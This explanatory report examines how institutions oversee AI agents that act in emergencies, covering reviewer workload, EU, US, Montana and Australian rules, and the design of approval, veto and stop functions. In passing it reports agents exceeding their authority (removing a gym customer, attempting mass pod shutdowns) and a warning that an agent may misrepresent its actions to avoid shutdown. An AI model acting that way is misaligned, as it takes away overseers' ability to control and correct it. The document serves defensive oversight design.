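Veto mode would remove the delay but not the workload. In an hour, the agent would carry out all 240 actions and the reviewers would check 80, leaving 160 unchecked. Suppose the agent wrongly takes a ward's medication server offline, and the ward can work safely without it for 60 minutes. A reviewer who reaches that action after two hours can't reverse it in time.

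Sorting requests by urgency would help if the software sorted them correctly. A reviewer who sees only the requests that an AI marked as important depends on the AI for both the ranking and the proposal.

### Is human review worth keeping?

Defenders of human review say that even an imperfect reviewer stops some errors that would otherwise do harm, and that staff who investigate alarms stay familiar with the system and can take over when it fails. Two cases support the first claim. The university analysts supplied local knowledge that the agent lacked, and people at Kenwood High School correctly cancelled the false gun alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in critical security work.

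The claim about skill has narrower support. The older experiments suggest that people recover better from a failure if they have been doing part of the task. Clicking "approve" may not count as doing part of it, so researchers need to test separately whether review preserves the ability to work by hand.

Critics reply that review under pressure is a formality that protects the institution. Gaube and colleagues draw on Ben Green's 2022 criticism of oversight policies to warn that the mere presence of supervisors can create an illusion of control. They also cite Madeleine Elish's 2019 work on "moral crumple zones", in which the supervisor takes the blame for failures that designers or managers caused, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If the night technician approves a harmful isolation, an inquiry will find the technician's name on the approval, although the hospital decided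 how many requests one person had to handle.

The Cipher Brief's objection that rushed review only adds delay supports the critics. The problem is more serious with weapons. Gaube and colleagues note that some scholars question whether meaningful human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons is ethically defensible at all.

The critics' best evidence is that Anthropic's catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as requests accumulated. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were safe. Bono's results are evidence against calling all review a formality, because his analysts were not clearly more likely to accept a false alarm when they saw the AI's verdict.

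Others think review can work if institutions change what they ask reviewers to do. Faas and colleagues gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred learning where the AI was weak and concentrating on borderline cases.

Changing the evidence an agent provides may help too. Analysts at the university used the agent on three alerts in its first four weeks. They used it on 105 in the following two months, after it began attaching screenshots from the original security tools. The screenshots let them confirm its statements without repeating the search. But these counts measure willingness to use the agent, and a convincing screenshot could also lead someone to trust a wrong conclusion.

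Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, though it takes time that an emergency may not allow. *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that delaying the AI's advice may lead experienced analysts to rely on it too little. Its own design shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer.

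Reviewers might also do better with fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, although they may reject many plans for reasons of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

On balance, the case for redesigning the task is the most persuasive of the three, although none of these studies measured how many harmful actions a redesigned review would stop in an emergency. The hospital could group its 60 hourly requests into six plans and allow ten minutes for each. Reviewing them would take one hour instead of three, so two reviewers would each have half their time free for difficult cases. If the hospital could not staff this review at night, it could limit the agent then to actions that are safe without a reviewer.

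## What the law requires of a public institution

A law may oblige an institution to have a person oversee its AI even if that person would miss many of the AI's errors. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law of this kind. Under the Act, an institution may let a system close a valve or isolate a computer without a person's approval. But if the system counts as high-risk, the Act sets conditions on how the supplier builds it and how the institution uses it.

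### Which systems are high-risk in the EU

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts and medical devices, when the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III lists sensitive uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, covers AI meant to serve as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying homes and businesses with water, gas, heating or electricity.

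The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a valve controller sold only to save electricity would still be a safety component if a fault could leave a neighbourhood without safe drinking water.

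In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*. They are not binding, and they note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The first five rows below are examples from the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The other rows apply the Act's wording to further cases.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
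| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | Safety component in the supply of water |
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes | Directly protects the building and the people in it |
| Cameras or radar guarding an infrastructure site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protect the site |
| Software that watches a grid operator's network and alerts staff to intruders | No | Used solely for cybersecurity |
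| Forecasts of electricity demand | No | Other equipment handles safety |
| Agent that isolates computers in a hospital | Probably not | The infrastructure entry does not list hospitals |
| AI that locks a school's doors after a gun alert | Probably not | The entry does not list schools, though recognising faces could bring the system under another one |
| AI that dispatches police or ambulances | Yes | Annex III has a separate entry for emergency dispatch |
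| AI safety component of a lift | Yes, if the lift needs an outside assessment | Annex I |

An agent that could disconnect a hospital's medication server may therefore not be subject to duties that apply to a pressure sensor. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the infrastructure entry a "narrow gateway". A hospital outside the entry has fewer legal duties, even though a wrong disconnection would endanger its patients just as much.

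Cybersecurity agents at utilities are harder to classify. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. But the software in the Commission's example only sends alerts and runs separately from the equipment that controls the grid. An agent that can cut the connection between a control room and its pumps might endanger people if it failed, which would make it a safety component under the new definition. Until a court or the final guidelines settle the question, a water utility would be wise to treat such an agent as high-risk.

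Adding a human approver does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the draft guidelines a system's intended purpose determines its class, whether or not people are involved. Splitting a task into harmless-looking steps may not avoid the high-risk class either, because the draft covers agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, according to another firm, Arthur Cox.

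The Commission's examples are less clear about systems that advise. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions such as shutdowns is high-risk, but one that warns grid operators of a coming outage is not, because it is one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. An institution that wants to rely on this exception should be able to show that it could keep operating safely with the AI switched off.

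### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the institution using it. Article 14 sets human oversight requirements for the provider, and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer. The Omnibus left the wording of both articles unchanged.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

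- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each action. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Veto mode can meet the article's requirements. Automatic mode can less easily meet them, because someone must still be able to notice a fault and stop the system even if nobody watches each action.

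Under Article 26, the institution must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital whose technician needed a manager's password to reconnect a server would have trouble meeting the requirement for authority. The institution must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them, and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system.

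An institution can also become the provider by changing an AI system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. For example, a water utility might put a general-purpose agent built for office tasks in charge of emergency valves. The utility would then take on the provider's duties, including the Article 14 design requirements and the technical documentation. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must then share documents, known limitations and ways the system can fail, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility should therefore check the contract before giving the agent control of the valves.

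Institutions have had little official detail on how to meet Article 14. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover classification, and Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission plans further guidelines on compliance. Harmonised standards, which give suppliers a recognised way to show that they comply, were also late, and the European Parliament and the Council gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

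### When the EU duties begin

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. Systems on the Annex III list, such as AI that controls water valves or sheds electrical load as a safety component, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Systems covered by Annex I, such as AI in a lift, have until 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into separate machinery rules, which should apply by 2 August 2028.

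Some systems have longer to comply. If a supplier has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties begin, it can keep selling identical units without meeting them. A significant design change ends this exemption, so an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying AI every few months might soon lose it. Public authorities also face a final deadline, which the newsletter datalawgy gives as 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for their use (*Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

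An institution that buys an older system in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years without the Act's high-risk protections. It could secure much of that protection by writing the requirements of Article 14 into the purchase contract.

### US federal agencies

The US government's rules cover some uses that the EU's leave out. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets out how federal agencies must manage their own AI. This Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo, M-25-21, does not apply to cities, states or private utilities, or to AI used as part of a national security system.

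M-25-21 replaced an earlier memorandum, and OMB could replace it too. It schedules agency compliance plans until 2036, which suggests OMB meant it to last, but an agency should confirm it is still in force before relying on it.

AI is "high-impact" under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety. As in the EU, this can be true whether or not a person oversees the decision. Vought also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include:

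- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, government facilities and emergency services;
- fire and life safety systems in buildings;
- control of access to government facilities, and their security;
- weapons detection in law enforcement.

An AI that locks the doors of a federal office would therefore be presumed high-impact, but the EU's infrastructure entry would probably not cover it. An official can override the presumption by explaining in writing why the use does not meet the definition. The memorandum does not cover systems that follow only rules written by people, such as relays.

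Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. The agency must then monitor the AI, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. The AI must also have, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and must safely stop using AI that does not comply.

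Vought allows for actions that cannot wait for human approval. In a footnote, he gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm. He writes that requiring a person to approve its activation would not be practicable, but that the agency must still decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer approves them, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. An agency should hesitate to use this exemption for a trial on working valves, which could do as much harm as full use of the same system.

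### Montana's missing shutdown duty

A Montana law that the governor signed on 16 April 2025 does not require shutdowns of AI-controlled critical infrastructure, although Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) describes the bill as "requiring" them.

As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required an organisation using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The organisation would also have had to test a fallback and review it every year. Lawmakers removed both duties by amendment.

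As passed, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The organisation writes the policy "after deploying the system", so the AI can lawfully start operating before any policy exists. A plan made under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The act names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty.

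The law's reach is also uncertain. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but lawmakers did not define that term. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) excludes cybersecurity tools. The list of facilities in Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) includes power stations, dams, water treatment plants and pump stations, but not hospitals or schools. It does not mention water mains either, so the law covers a valve inside a pump station but may not cover the same valve under a street.

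The original bill already required the organisation to consider disruption from a shutdown, and the tested fallback was meant to keep the plant running. Both respond to an objection that supporters of a light rule could raise, that a poorly timed shutdown might itself cut off the water.

### Australia's guidance on agents

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology standards for federal agencies, has added best-practice guidance on AI agents to its technical standard for AI. Under the guidance, agencies should settle who may make which decisions, and who is accountable, before they deploy an agent. They should also define when the agent needs approval, limit what it may plan, and monitor it for changes in behaviour.

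The standard names human-on-the-loop oversight, or veto mode, as one suitable arrangement. It also recommends logs of the agent's reasoning, a kill switch and a way to restore the last known safe state. Restoring an earlier state works well for a deleted file, but if a utility reopens a valve that was closed because of a real burst, the street floods again.

### One wrong closure under four sets of rules

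Suppose a publicly owned water utility lets an AI isolate burst pipes. The AI closes valves within 20 seconds of detecting a sudden rise in flow, without human approval. One night, firefighters connect hoses to several hydrants. The AI mistakes the extra flow for a burst and cuts off their water.

The table shows the main duties each set of rules would impose if it applied. In practice, the US row applies only where a federal agency runs the water system, as in some national parks, and the Montana row applies if the valves belong to a listed facility.

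| Rules | What the utility must document | Who must be able to intervene | Who answers for the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs and serious incidents; in practice also who oversees the AI and their training | A trained person with authority to override and stop the AI | The provider for its design, the utility for its use and supervision |
| US M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment, an independent review and signed acceptance of the risk | Whoever the agency's oversight process designates; a fail-safe where practicable | The agency, with a named official who accepted the risk |
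| Montana | A risk management policy, written after deployment | Nobody specified | Not specified; other laws on damage apply |
| Australian guidance | Decision rights, accountability, approval points and reasoning logs | A person who can observe and halt the AI | Whoever the agency made accountable in advance |

The EU utility does not have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The Act requires many public bodies to do this for most Annex III uses, but it exempts critical infrastructure. An outside body does not have to certify the system either, because among Annex III systems that step currently applies only to biometric ones. The utility will mostly depend on the provider's assessment of the system, which gives it a reason to run its own tests.

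Responsibility in the EU depends on why the AI made the mistake. If the provider never tested whether the model could distinguish hydrant use from a burst pipe, it may have breached its design duties. If the provider instructed the utility to suspend automatic closures during a fire and nobody did, the utility is at fault. If the night operator ignored an alarm, investigators should also ask whether the utility had given that person the training, time and authority to respond. If they don't, they may blame the operator for the utility's staffing decision.

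A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, though each EU country decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies. People whose building burned down would seek compensation under other laws, and national law determines when a public utility has to pay. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product, so people could claim against the manufacturer of a defective system that went on sale after 9 December 2026. M-25-21 gives the public no rights, so an injured person in the United States would need another legal basis for a claim.

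The utility should therefore name a senior official who is accountable for the decision to allow automatic closures, as the American memorandum requires when someone accepts the risk. That official can change the operating limits or pay for another operator, which the person on the night shift usually can't do.

### When the duty exceeds what a person can do

Suppose the fire engine carries enough water for five minutes. The operator needs three minutes to notice the closure, four to reach the fire service and learn what happened, and one to decide. Reopening the valve takes another six, because opening it too fast could send a damaging pressure surge through the pipes. The total is 14 minutes, so the firefighters go nine minutes without water.

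This utility could satisfy much of Article 14 on paper. The operator understands the AI and has a working stop button and the authority to reverse the AI's decision. But pressing the button stops only the AI and leaves the valve closed. It is also unclear what halting in a safe state would mean here, since the valve is safer closed during a burst but open during a fire.

The duty to keep people aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. In the Microsoft phishing experiment, many analysts missed threats even after being warned about the AI's errors. A utility can train its operators as the law requires and still have no evidence that they will catch a wrong closure.

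Article 14 can be read as requiring only appropriate and proportionate oversight, with measures built into the system counting towards it. The utility could then control the danger through limits set in advance and keep the operator for problems that develop more slowly. On a stricter reading, Article 14 requires effective oversight by people, and an operator who can only watch the water run out does not provide it. The utility would then have to change what the AI may do. It could not comply by hiring more operators, because 11 minutes of work would remain even if the alarm were immediate.

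Vought's footnote addresses this case more directly, because it lets an agency choose another form of oversight when approval is impracticable. But it sets no test for whether the alternative is good enough. An agency could comply by setting a well-designed limit or by doing little more than reviewing the logs once a month.

Under any of these rules, the utility can identify the closures that nobody could reverse in time and record what protects people from each one. For instance, it might let the AI reduce the flow in a main that supplies hydrants, but not shut the main until the fire service confirms that no crew is using them. If the main really had burst, the street would flood for longer, and the official who accepted the risk would have to justify the extra flooding too.

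## Designing approval, veto and stop functions

An institution has to choose a mode of oversight for each action, because the same AI agent may be able to isolate both an office laptop and the server that holds patients' medication records.

### The design procedure

Designers can work through seven steps:

1. List every action the system could take with the access it has, including actions nobody wants it to take.
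2. Rate each action by its impact, the likelihood that the system takes it wrongly, and whether staff can reverse it before it does harm.
3. Choose the mode of oversight, after checking whether a person could respond in the time available.
4. Set operating limits, such as how often the system may take the action and on which equipment.
5. Decide what happens if nobody answers a request or a warning.
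6. Name the person with authority to approve or reverse the action, and a deputy, for every shift.
7. Define who can withdraw the system's authority, on what grounds and by what means.

Designers can easily leave actions off the list in step 1. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). A list of intended actions would have included booking a class but not removing a customer. To find unintended actions, designers have to examine what the agent's account can do, and they may still miss an action that depends on a software flaw.

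The impact and likelihood ratings in step 2 are more useful if designers keep them separate. If they score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two, a rare mistake that could kill a patient (5 × 1) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5).

Later steps can force a change to earlier ones. If nobody on the night shift has authority to approve isolating a server, the hospital must give someone that authority, choose another mode for the night or narrow the action. Authority over single actions is different from accountability for the whole system. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of their AI use.

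### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends classifying an AI agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, as in step 2. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued this advice jointly in May 2026.

The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise an agent that mistook a medication server for a spare machine could also decide that isolating the server needed no approval. High-impact actions should wait for a person's approval. The agencies' examples of damaging errors include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should also wait, since the logs may be the only evidence of what the agent did.

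An uncertain agent should stop and escalate to a person. This works well in an office, where an unfinished task can often wait until morning. But much is uncertain in an emergency, so a cautious agent may stop just when a hospital needs it, leaving an intruder free to continue. The guidance doesn't cover what should happen if the person doesn't answer.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Under a strict reading, an agent could only do supporting work in a crisis. It could gather logs, find out who is on duty and draft a response plan, but a person or a fixed rule would have to disconnect the medication server. The advice about high-impact actions would then mainly serve to stop an agent from drifting beyond its low-risk task. A looser reading would let agents take high-impact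 actions once a person has approved them.

The Australian Signals Directorate allows somewhat more in its advice to governments and critical infrastructure. As in its advice on cyber defence, it accepts automatic responses that are narrow, preapproved and reversible. The directorate also tells boards to accept that rapid repairs will sometimes briefly take internet-facing services offline, so it does not treat every interruption as worse than a delay. Isolating an office laptop fits all of this advice, but isolating a clinical server does so only if the hospital can make the action narrow and reversible.

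The agencies expect to need this caution until security practices, tests and standards for agents mature. Someone who favours more autonomy could fairly object that the agencies discuss the harm an agent can cause by acting at length, but barely discuss the harm caused by waiting. That objection supports using fixed rules that respond faster as much as it supports giving agents more autonomy.

### What each safeguard costs

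An approval screen should show what the system wants to do, the evidence for it, and what would happen if the reviewer approved or refused. For the medication server, it might show the failed logins in the original log and name the 12 wards that use the server. It might also say that nurses can work from printed lists for 60 minutes, that the intruder could arrive in 15 minutes, and that the system will not act unless someone approves. A fixed program should take these facts from the hospital's own records, because a summary written by the agent may make its proposal sound better than it is. This requires someone to keep the list of wards up to date and the reviewer to read the screen.

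People also learn to avoid approval screens that appear often. Anthropic reports that 62% of users of its programming agent have bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command. A hospital can remove those options, but staff who receive too many requests may then approve them without reading them. The hospital would do better to reserve the screen for a few serious actions.

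A timed veto, in which the system announces an action and waits for objections, delays every correct action. It is useless if the announcement goes to a phone that nobody is carrying. The screen should state that the action will go ahead unless someone objects. Some designers describe a system as having human approval when it proceeds after five minutes without an answer. A board that chooses such a system should know that it has chosen a timed veto.

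The default on silence should depend on which mistake would cost more. Let D be the loss if a real threat meets no response, with p (the chance that the alarm is true) and F (the cost of a wrong action) as in the earlier cost comparison. After the wait, acting costs less on average if pD > (1 − p)F, which is the same as:

p > F / (F + D)

Suppose that wrongly isolating the medication server costs 200,000 euros and that an attack on it costs 500,000. If no one answers the approval request, the system should isolate the server only if more than about 29% of such alarms are true.

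An attacker can exploit whichever default applies when no manager answers a request for approval. If the default is to do nothing, the attacker can strike at 4 a.m. If it is to act, a false alarm at that hour can get the hospital to disconnect its own server. The hospital should therefore choose a default whose consequences it could tolerate until morning, and reduce the number of unanswered requests. If each manager answers 80% of calls in time, calling one leaves 20% of requests unanswered, but calling two at once and accepting the first answer leaves only 4%, provided they miss calls independently.

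Two-person approval slows decisions because both people must answer and agree. In this example, 36% of requests would not get both answers. If each person catches half of the wrong actions, together they would catch 75%, but if each also rejects 5% of the right actions, together they would block almost 10% of them. The second reviewer adds less if they can see that the first has already approved. Two-person approval therefore suits rare, irreversible decisions that can wait for hours, such as overwriting patient records with an old copy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a variant in which several agents must agree before a high-stakes request goes to a person. The agents' check takes little time, but copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

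Rate and scope limits work without anyone's attention. Anthropic describes an agent at the company that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software). An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran. If it had missed them, a limit of 50 pods an hour would still have contained most of the damage. The program that executes the commands should enforce the limit across all agents, because some agents can create others to help them, and ten agents with separate limits of 50 could still isolate 500 computers an hour. But if an attack infected 400 computers, a limit of 50 an hour would leave the last of them connected for about seven hours unless a person raised the limit.

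A temporary action ends by itself unless someone renews it. If an agent wrongly isolates a hospital laptop at 2 a.m. and nobody notices until 8, a two-hour expiry saves four hours of disruption. But an infected laptop would also rejoin the network at 4. The hospital can reduce this danger by giving the laptop access only to security updates after the expiry. It should not let the agent renew its own actions, since the agent may repeat its mistake. Expiry is unsuitable where the danger may outlast any timer, such as when a closed door is holding back smoke.

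### The trading pause of 6 May 2010

A machine can also give people more time by pausing a situation. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated and published their account as *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

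Much of the selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The regulators' staff, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), describe one automatic program that had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth roughly $1.9 billion, of the 75,000 it was meant to sell. Over the same minutes, "fundamental" sellers as a group sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while "fundamental" buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

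During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was meant to keep falling prices from triggering stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each such sale could have pushed the price down further and triggered the next.

A five-second pause gives a person time to cancel an order but not to find out why a market is falling, and trading programs could use the time as well. The pause came exactly at the day's lowest price, so this one event can't show how much of the recovery it caused. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51, into a rising market, so the firm had evidently not used the pause to stop it.

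Regulators later expanded their use of pauses. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any stock whose price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee concluded the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, though it had an interest in presenting its own system as a success.

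The trading pause worked without disadvantaging either side because it stopped buyers and sellers together. But pausing a hospital's defensive agent does not stop the intruder, and pausing the closing of a flood gate does not stop the water from rising. A pause can also do harm halfway through a sequence. For example, a switch to backup power may disconnect the mains before it connects the generator, and a pause between those steps would leave the wards without electricity.

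A hospital can copy the exchange more closely by temporarily freezing whatever is at risk. For example, it could block large file transfers out of the network for ten minutes while staff investigate. An intruder could not steal many records in that time, and the wards could keep using the records. But the block would not stop an intruder from encrypting them.

### A stop that removes access

A pause ends by itself, but sometimes staff need to revoke the system's authority altogether. A stop button that just sends the agent an instruction works only if the agent carries it out. An agent that has crashed or is following an intruder's instructions may not stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown.

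The stop function should therefore act on the agent's access, through equipment that the agent doesn't control. It should:

- cancel the passwords and digital keys of the agent and of any agents it has created;
- end the connections they already have open;
- discard commands that are waiting to run;
- let any sequence already under way reach a safe point;
- preserve the logs.

Cancelling a password is not enough if other systems check it only once. Suppose the medication server checks the agent's permission only when the agent logs in at midnight. If staff cancel the permission at 2 a.m., the agent's open connection may still work. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request and replacing permanent passwords with temporary ones. If an agent's access lapses every five minutes unless a separate program renews it, a failed attempt to cancel it matters less. However,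 a fault in the renewing program could shut the agent out during a real attack.

Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has done, so staff also need a list of its recent actions and a way to undo each one. It makes sense to let anyone on shift stop the agent but to let only a named person restart it. A mistaken restart could put a faulty agent back in charge, while a mistaken stop would slow the hospital somewhat. But an intruder with a stolen staff account could also stop the agent to switch off the defence. A physical switch in a staffed room would make this harder, and staff should practise using it.

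Institutions can also reduce an AI's authority in stages. Anthropic's programming agent goes back to asking for approval after the automatic check has blocked it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. The agencies similarly recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. But the right response to an unusual emergency may also look unexpected, so the system should alert a person who can restore the permissions.

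### Transferring control to a person

After a stop, somebody else has to take over the work. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), provides terms for this. A control point is a part of the system where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a command. A span of control is the set of control points that someone uses for a particular purpose. In a transfer of control, one controller releases the control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). A controller may be a person or another external agent.

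Suppose a hospital technician takes over from a defensive agent at 2:10 a.m. The agent has isolated 12 computers, and five more commands are waiting. The technician needs to see this before she takes control. She then selects network isolation as her span of control and leaves door control with the security desk. The stop function cancels the agent's access and discards the five commands. Finally, she confirms that she has control, which ISO/IEC mention as a possible part of engagement.

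The order of the handover steps matters because a gap or an overlap can do harm. If the agent releases control at 2:10 and the technician confirms at 2:14, nobody responds to the intruder for four minutes. If she starts before the agent has released control, she may reconnect a server that the agent then isolates again. A fixed rule can cover the gap by keeping existing isolations in place until she confirms. The time required for the handover should also include those four minutes.

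ISO/IEC count uncertain states as unsafe, so a system isn't in a safe state if its screen displays "agent stopped" but the technician can't tell which computers are isolated. They also define an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or carry out instructions. This could happen in a hospital if the stop command travels over a network that the agent can disconnect. A separate line to the stop function would prevent this.

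### Six actions in an invented hospital

The table applies the procedure to a public hospital with one technician on duty at night, a security desk staffed at all hours, and managers on call. All the figures are invented.

The AI sends requests to a separate program, which enforces the limits and carries out the actions. An AI agent makes the requests about computers, and a forecasting model makes those about power. Requests about smoke and doors come from a trained model that analyses camera images, because cyber agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions in physical plant.

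| Action | Time available | Reversibility | Mode | Operating limit | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop | 10 minutes | A technician can reconnect it in 5 minutes | Automatic | 20 an hour; expires after 4 hours | The laptop stays isolated until expiry, then gets security updates only |
| Isolate the medication server | 20 minutes | Staff have 60 minutes to reconnect it while wards use printed lists | Approval for full isolation; veto, with a 5-minute wait, for cutting only its office and internet links | The partial cut keeps the ward links open and expires after 2 hours | The partial cut goes ahead; full isolation does not |
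| Close a smoke damper, a flap in a ventilation duct | Under a minute | Staff can reopen it in a minute | Automatic | One ventilation zone; no operating theatres or isolation rooms; the AI cannot reopen it | The damper stays closed until staff reset it |
| Lock outer doors against entry | Under a minute | Guards can unlock them in seconds, but may be too late for someone in danger outside | Veto | Never the emergency entrance; everyone can still leave; expires after 10 minutes | The doors stay locked until expiry |
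| Unlock inner doors on a dementia ward | 3 minutes | Staff can relock them in seconds, but may have to look for a patient | Veto, with a 60-second wait | Only the door to the next corridor, whose other exits stay locked unless the fire alarm sounds | The door unlocks |
| Switch to backup power before an expected failure | 30 minutes | Staff can switch back in 10 minutes, with another brief interruption | Approval | Once a day; the generator must already be running steadily | The hospital stays on mains power |

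Conventional equipment still closes dampers and releases doors when a smoke detector goes off, and starts the generator when the mains fail. The AI can't block these independent safety functions. It can only act earlier, so inaction is an acceptable default for backup power. If the manager doesn't answer and the mains fail, the generator still starts after a short interruption, during which battery-backed equipment keeps running.

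The outer doors work somewhat like the trading pause. A false gun alert inconveniences visitors for up to ten minutes, and they can still use the emergency entrance. The doors stay locked if the guard at the security desk does not respond, because the guard may be busy or may have been attacked. A gunman could also use the emergency entrance, so the lock gives only partial protection.

### The two hardest choices

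The medication server is a difficult case because patients may suffer if the system disconnects it wrongly or leaves it connected during an attack. After an alarm, the system takes one minute to assess the evidence. It then calls the duty manager and the technician, waits five minutes, and takes another minute to cut the office and internet links. This takes 7 minutes in total, leaving 13 to spare.

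The partial cut stops incoming results from an outside laboratory, so staff have to phone for urgent ones. Suppose a wrong cut costs 5,000 euros and an attack it would have prevented costs 500,000. By the formula for silence, the cut is worthwhile if more than about 1% of alarms are true, compared with 29% for full isolation. A hospital where one alarm in ten is true should therefore let the partial cut go ahead if nobody answers, but require a person's approval for full isolation.

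The system waits before even this minimally disruptive action so that a manager can cancel the cut if the alarm comes from planned maintenance. Someone who puts speed first may object to the delay, but the time margin can absorb it. If the hospital's tests show that an intruder could reach the server in six minutes, it should drop the wait. For someone who puts human control first, an automatic cut on a clinical server should be easier to accept because the board has approved it in advance, nurses keep their access, and the cut expires. The main weakness is that the cut won't stop an intruder who is already on a ward computer. If nobody answers in that case, the hospital may lose the server. It accepts that risk so that software can't cut nurses off from medication records on its own.

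Locking the inner doors protects patients with dementia on most nights but could kill them in a fire. The AI matters only when a camera appears to show smoke and no detector has gone off. The system then prompts the ward's nurse to confirm or cancel the unlocking, and unlocks the doors if the nurse doesn't answer within 60 seconds. Waiting the full 60 seconds leaves two of the three available minutes for moving patients.

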